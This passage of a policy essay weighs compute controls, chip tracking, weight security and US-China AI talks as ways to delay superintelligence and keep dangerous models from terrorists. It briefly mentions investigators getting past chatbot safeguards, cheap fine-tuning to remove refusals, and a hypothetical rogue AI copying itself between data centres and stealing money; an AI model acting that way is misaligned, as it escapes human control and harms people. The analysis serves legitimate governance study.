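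The transformer is an awkward example for this argument. It may work best at large scale, but its inventors needed very little compute to find it, and their own small experiments are the source of the estimated gain of 20 to 50. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that people may first discover such methods in small experiments. A strict limit would probably not have prevented the transformer's invention, but it would have prevented anyone from building GPT-4 with it or learning how well it worked at that size.

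Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, raises a related objection. He argues that small experiments can often predict what will work in large ones, and that progress in methods hasn't slowed even though few organisations can now afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that leading companies' "small" experiments may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. The MIRI draft would put most experiments of that size in registered data centres. Those that took more than 10²² FLOP could use only approved methods, so they couldn't legally test new ones.

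DeepSeek's experience shows how much researchers can do with fewer chips. American export controls kept the company from buying the best ones. Its final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips to train a version of Llama 3 that performed no better than DeepSeek-V3. But training DeepSeek-V3 still took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit in the MIRI draft.

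A strict limit on compute could delay superintelligence, perhaps by years, if building it requires something like present methods. For the halt to last decades, the ban on research would also have to work, and inspectors would find that part hardest to check.

### Who would control the chips

Whoever decided who could use the world's AI chips would have a great deal of power. Monitoring chips would also intrude on people more than existing controls on uranium do, though supporters of chip controls often compare the two. Inspectors can watch a nuclear power station without watching the people who use its electricity, but AI chips do many kinds of work directly for their users, so checking for misuse means looking at what those users are doing. An aspiring dictator who ran the controls could deny chips to his opponents and keep plenty for himself. Forethought counts heads of state among the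 people most likely to seize power with AI, and these controls would give them more power.

Sastry and colleagues accept that controlling compute risks concentrating power. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, monitoring chips in ways that protect privacy, and reviewing the controls regularly. They would use the controls only against dangers serious enough to justify acting before any harm has occurred.

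Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because without a treaty they expect a private company to build the first superintelligence. Between one and ten people would then control it, if anyone could. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict exports of sensitive technology. Aguirre admits that his plan looks a lot like nationalising computation, but thinks it is much safer than letting a government merge with the AI companies and own the most powerful systems. He also suggests that chips could require permission from several authorities, so that no single authority could control them.

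How convincing this is depends on whether somebody would otherwise build a superintelligence soon. If so, a new bureaucracy with dangerous powers may well be the smaller risk. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will gain power over the world only slowly, people would live under these controls for decades to prevent something that wasn't about to happen.

The two-member council in MIRI's draft treaty could change the treaty without any other country's consent. The main protection against abuse is rivalry between the United States and China, since each would have a veto and its own inspectors. That might stop either from using the treaty to dominate the other, but it wouldn't protect smaller countries if the two cooperated, or protect citizens from their own government. Foreign inspectors would be looking for illegal training runs, and a government that used its new powers to take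 chips away from journalists or an opposition party wouldn't necessarily be breaking the treaty.

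## Controlling compute to keep dangerous AI from small groups

A cap on the largest training runs wouldn't stop a terrorist who could download a dangerous model instead of training one. People who expect dangerous AI to spread therefore also want controls on trained models and on who can use them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes such a plan. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI when they wrote it.

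### Why terrorists need different treatment from states

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect governments to restrain one another by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call "mutual assured AI malfunction" after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a country racing towards superintelligence would endanger every other country, whether it lost control of the system or used it to dominate them. Its rivals would therefore have reason to spy on the project, corrupt its training runs or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

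Critics doubt that this would work, because a country could put its data centre deep underground and its rivals might not be able to tell whether the system inside was about to become dangerous. The paper argues that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and that rivals could sabotage it during construction. That is a reasonable answer to the problem of underground construction, but it doesn't help rivals tell when a system is about to become dangerous, because a better method can make a system much more capable without visibly changing the building.

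Such threats would not deter a suicidal cult. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want to deter states but limit what terrorists can do. They think rival governments can cooperate on this because none of them gains if terrorists get such weapons. They cite as a precedent the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure enriched uranium and chemical weapons in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed.

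### Tracking chips like uranium

The plan would treat advanced AI chips much as governments treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identified the chips and the buyer, and even trusted owners would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still there, and officials would verify that owners had disposed of old ones. The chips could also disable themselves if someone took them across a forbidden border or connected them to unapproved chips.

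The comparison with uranium fits training a model better than running one. Every nuclear bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, but an AI model needs an enormous amount of compute only once, for training. After that, anyone with a copy can run it on perhaps a dozen chips. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between a model's compute and its test scores, and conclude that restricting compute would substantially limit rogue actors. That is true of groups that train their own models, but a group that downloads a model doesn't need the compute used to train it.

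To stop such a group, the authorities would have to keep track of very small numbers of chips. Suppose the world has 10 million advanced chips and the authorities can account for 99.9% of them. (Both figures are invented.) The missing 10,000 could supply more than 800 groups with a dozen each. Built-in location checks wouldn't help much, because they are accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. They could show that someone had smuggled a chip abroad, but not that he had sold it to a cult in the same city.

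Hendrycks and his co-authors want several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. They don't claim that any single measure would be foolproof.

### Guarding models and checking customers

The second layer is to protect model weights only against theft by terrorists and disloyal employees. Keeping out the best government spies could take years, they argue, and would drive away many of the researchers American companies depend on. At most of these companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals.

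They think that publishing a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction could be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it. This makes sense if terrorists are the main worry, since a government that steals a model has good reasons not to share it with them. They therefore propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

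Deciding which models had crossed that line would be hard. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI ran before releasing an open-weight model in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. The top scorers, which included other companies' open-weight models, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

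But in the laboratory trial that same summer, beginners with AI were no more likely than those without it to complete the core tasks. A ban based on written tests might therefore have covered models that gave beginners little practical help. A ban based on laboratory trials would be more accurate, but a trial takes months. If a company publishes a model in the meantime, nobody can withdraw it.

For models that people rent, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend filters on requests and answers, along with "know your customer" checks like those at banks. A virologist who proved who she was could get help that an anonymous new user couldn't. A company could also ban users who tried to get around the safeguards, and they would need new identities to return. Governments would test the safeguards themselves, since much of the relevant weapons knowledge is classified. If somebody used a model to cause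 great harm, the law would presume that its developer was partly responsible.

The paper gives a fairly optimistic view of filters, reporting that some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got past their safeguards. But GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of four popular chatbots in less than 12 hours each. Identity checks would make it riskier to keep trying, but they wouldn't stop someone like Bruce Ivins, whose job would have got him through.

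### Whether it matters that terrorists won't be first

One objection to this part of the plan is that no terrorist group will build the first superintelligence. The Islamic State, for example, will not overtake companies that spend billions of dollars a year trying to build it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors can accept this, but weaker AI would then have to give small groups of terrorists a realistic chance of killing huge numbers of people in a way that defenders couldn't stop. Controls would also have to keep that AI from such groups long enough to make a difference.

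The paper does argue that attackers have the advantage in biology and against power and water systems, whose operators may leave software flaws unfixed for years. Its main historical example, Aum Shinrikyo, is less helpful. The paper describes the group as having limited expertise and suggests that a similar group with AI could do far worse. But Aum already had a trained chemist, and a better way to spread sarin wouldn't have brought it close to causing a global catastrophe. A contagious disease might have, but nobody has yet shown that AI could help a group like Aum complete every step needed to release one.

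They also describe how somebody could take a capable system without safeguards and tell it to survive and spread, which wouldn't require terrorists to build anything. People have already tried this with an AI agent called ChaosGPT, which achieved nothing. A much stronger system might copy itself from one data centre to another and steal money to pay for more computing power. But the leading companies would by then have stronger systems, unless this one was the best its developer had. Those stronger systems could help to fight the rogue copy, or they might already have caused a disaster themselves.

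If the objection is right, terrorists are mainly a threat through mass-casualty attacks and perhaps pandemics, while the danger from superintelligence comes first from companies and states. Terrorism on that scale is still a good reason to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but it is a weaker reason for controls as intrusive as those proposed to prevent extinction.

### Which controls stop which route

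Each control in the table works against only some of the four ways to get a dangerous model.

| Control | Train | Rent | Download | Steal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Yes | No | Only if it covers very small numbers of chips | Only if it covers very small numbers of chips |
| Training thresholds | Yes | No | No | No |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | If the attacker rents chips | If the provider also sells the model | If the attacker rents chips | If the attacker rents chips |
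| Safeguards on rented models | No | Yes | No | No |
| Limits on publishing weights | No | No | Yes, for models not yet published | No |
| Security of weights | No | No | No | Yes |

Limits on training miss three of the four routes because a person who rents, downloads or steals a model uses one that somebody else has already trained, perhaps quite legally. He may want to train it a little more to stop it refusing his requests, but Esvelt's experiment suggests that this could cost only a few hundred dollars. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent (an assumed price), $300 pays for 100 hours. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, that gives

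10¹⁵ × 3,600 × 100 = 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The MIRI draft treaty, one of the strictest proposals, would allow almost 300 times as much further training on an existing model.

A worldwide limit could protect against all four routes if it were so low that nobody could train a dangerous model, because there would be nothing to rent, download or steal. But the limit would have to take effect before anyone trained such a model. Once a developer has published the weights, the main way to stop someone from using the model is to keep them from getting the chips to run it.

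#### What cloud companies could see

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the studies of falling training costs and compute governance described earlier, thinks cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could help with this. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after*, he points out that a cloud company can cut off a suspicious customer at any time, whereas a government loses most of its control over a chip once it is abroad. He suggests a register of everyone who has more than 5,000 chips, with some information about who is using large numbers of them and perhaps for what. A more extreme version is an international "compute bank", which would own large data centres and decide who could use them.

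A register like this suits large training runs. At the time of the interview, Heim thought that fewer than 100 organisations worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. But someone running a downloaded model might need only a dozen chips, which would be an ordinary order for a small business.

Cloud companies also know very little about what their customers are doing. They can usually tell only how many chips a customer used and for how long. Netflix runs on Amazon's computers even though Amazon has a competing video service, which Heim says is possible because Amazon can't see into Netflix's work. A cloud company could check the identity of every small customer, but it would have to look at the work itself to learn whether one of them was designing a vaccine or a weapon.

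### Why compute controls may not last

Because training keeps getting cheaper, a government would have to lower its monitoring threshold every year to keep people from training a particular dangerous model. It would watch a few dozen large companies at first, then universities, hospitals and film studios, and eventually people with powerful home computers. *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after* concluded that tracking every potentially dangerous collection of chips would by then be impractical and invasive. It estimated that this point was a decade or two away, and suggested that companies might delay it slightly by keeping their methods secret.

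Controls on running models may fail sooner, because some capable open-weight models already run on consumer graphics cards, and no government tracks those cards the way it might track chips in a data centre.

Controls on the newest systems could stay effective for longer. Heim says the compute used for the largest training runs was doubling every six months, or quadrupling every year, and the compute needed for any given ability wasn't falling that fast. If both trends continued, the newest models would still need large data centres. So compute controls could remain useful against a developer building superintelligence after they had stopped working against someone who wanted an older model's advice on growing a virus.

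Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that inspections could be less invasive if an AI examined the owner's code on site and reported only whether it broke the rules. They admit this is speculative. It would also be much easier to arrange at a few hundred data centres than in millions of homes.

#### What could replace them

Heim thinks governments should use the time they gain to prepare defences, and that governments and large companies should still have much better AI than anyone working at home. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, imagines "sentinel AIs" that watch the internet constantly and step in when someone starts to use AI for an attack. Heim thinks such systems might be enough, since most people don't want to commit mass murder, though he isn't sure that defence would need to be so automated.

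The AIs might have to fight one another within microseconds, too fast for people to take part in the decisions. Both men find this more terrifying than reassuring, though it may be the best option available.

This plan is more convincing for cyberattacks than for biology. A sentinel could block an intruder on a network, but it couldn't detect someone growing bacteria in a garage unless the garage had cameras, as in Bostrom's surveillance scenario. The plan also assumes that the best AI is under control and belongs to people who can be trusted with it, which people who fear the developers doubt.

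### Whether the United States and China could cooperate

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. If American companies alone stopped publishing dangerous models, terrorists could download Chinese ones instead, so most plans to limit the spread of AI need China's help.

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, one of a set of essays by members of both delegations, Kyle Chan makes three suggestions. The United States and China could agree on what their models should refuse to do, so that attackers couldn't switch to whichever country's models had weaker rules. They could share information about people who had tried to misuse AI. They could set up a hotline in case a terrorist attacked one country and made the attack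 appear to come from the other.

The first two would help mainly with rented models, but the hotline could be useful however the attacker got his model.

Two of the Chinese contributors support cooperation. Qi Haotian recommends starting with small, specific projects and warns against broad limits on the spread of AI, because poorer countries need AI for their development. That might allow a ban on publishing expert-level virology models, but little more. Zheng Lefeng argues that the two countries can't solve the problem alone, because attackers will go wherever the rules are weakest. Zheng also rejects controlling materials as nuclear agreements do, because AI models, data and computing power are spread across ordinary businesses. An American contributor, Michael O'Hanlon, agrees that computers and biological laboratories are harder to monitor than nuclear plants, but thinks that screening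 DNA orders and sharing information could still help.

#### What the governments had agreed by November 2026

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its chip export controls.

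The two governments tried again in 2026. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. China confirmed five days later that there would be a dialogue, but its statement, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), mentioned only developing and governing AI for everyone's benefit.

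By November Bessent was describing different aims. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the US and China to compare ways of testing models before release and keeping people in charge of them, and to warn each other of serious incidents. Better testing could make models harder for terrorists to misuse, but the article doesn't mention the protocol he had promised in May. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

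Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without a person's involvement. The next day, Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would cover or when negotiations would begin. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that Trump also told the summit in Shenzhen he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, so wider rules of the kind Zheng wants seem unlikely for now.

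Chips are the hardest subject for the United States and China to cooperate on. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that if the United States guards its chips as it guards uranium, China will do the same. But the United States also uses chip controls to hold China back. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened the rules on chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Better records of who has which chips would help to catch terrorists as well as Chinese companies that evade the controls, but China has little reason to help build a system that it expects the United States to use against it.

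Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that American officials kept export controls out of their proposal for an incident channel in September. The Carnegie Endowment also opposes trading chips for promises about safety. Keeping export controls separate from safety talks makes a small agreement easier to reach, but it leaves out chip tracking. By 21 November, neither government had announced any limit on publishing model weights, so the terms public by then would not stop a Chinese or American company from releasing a model that could help a terrorist.
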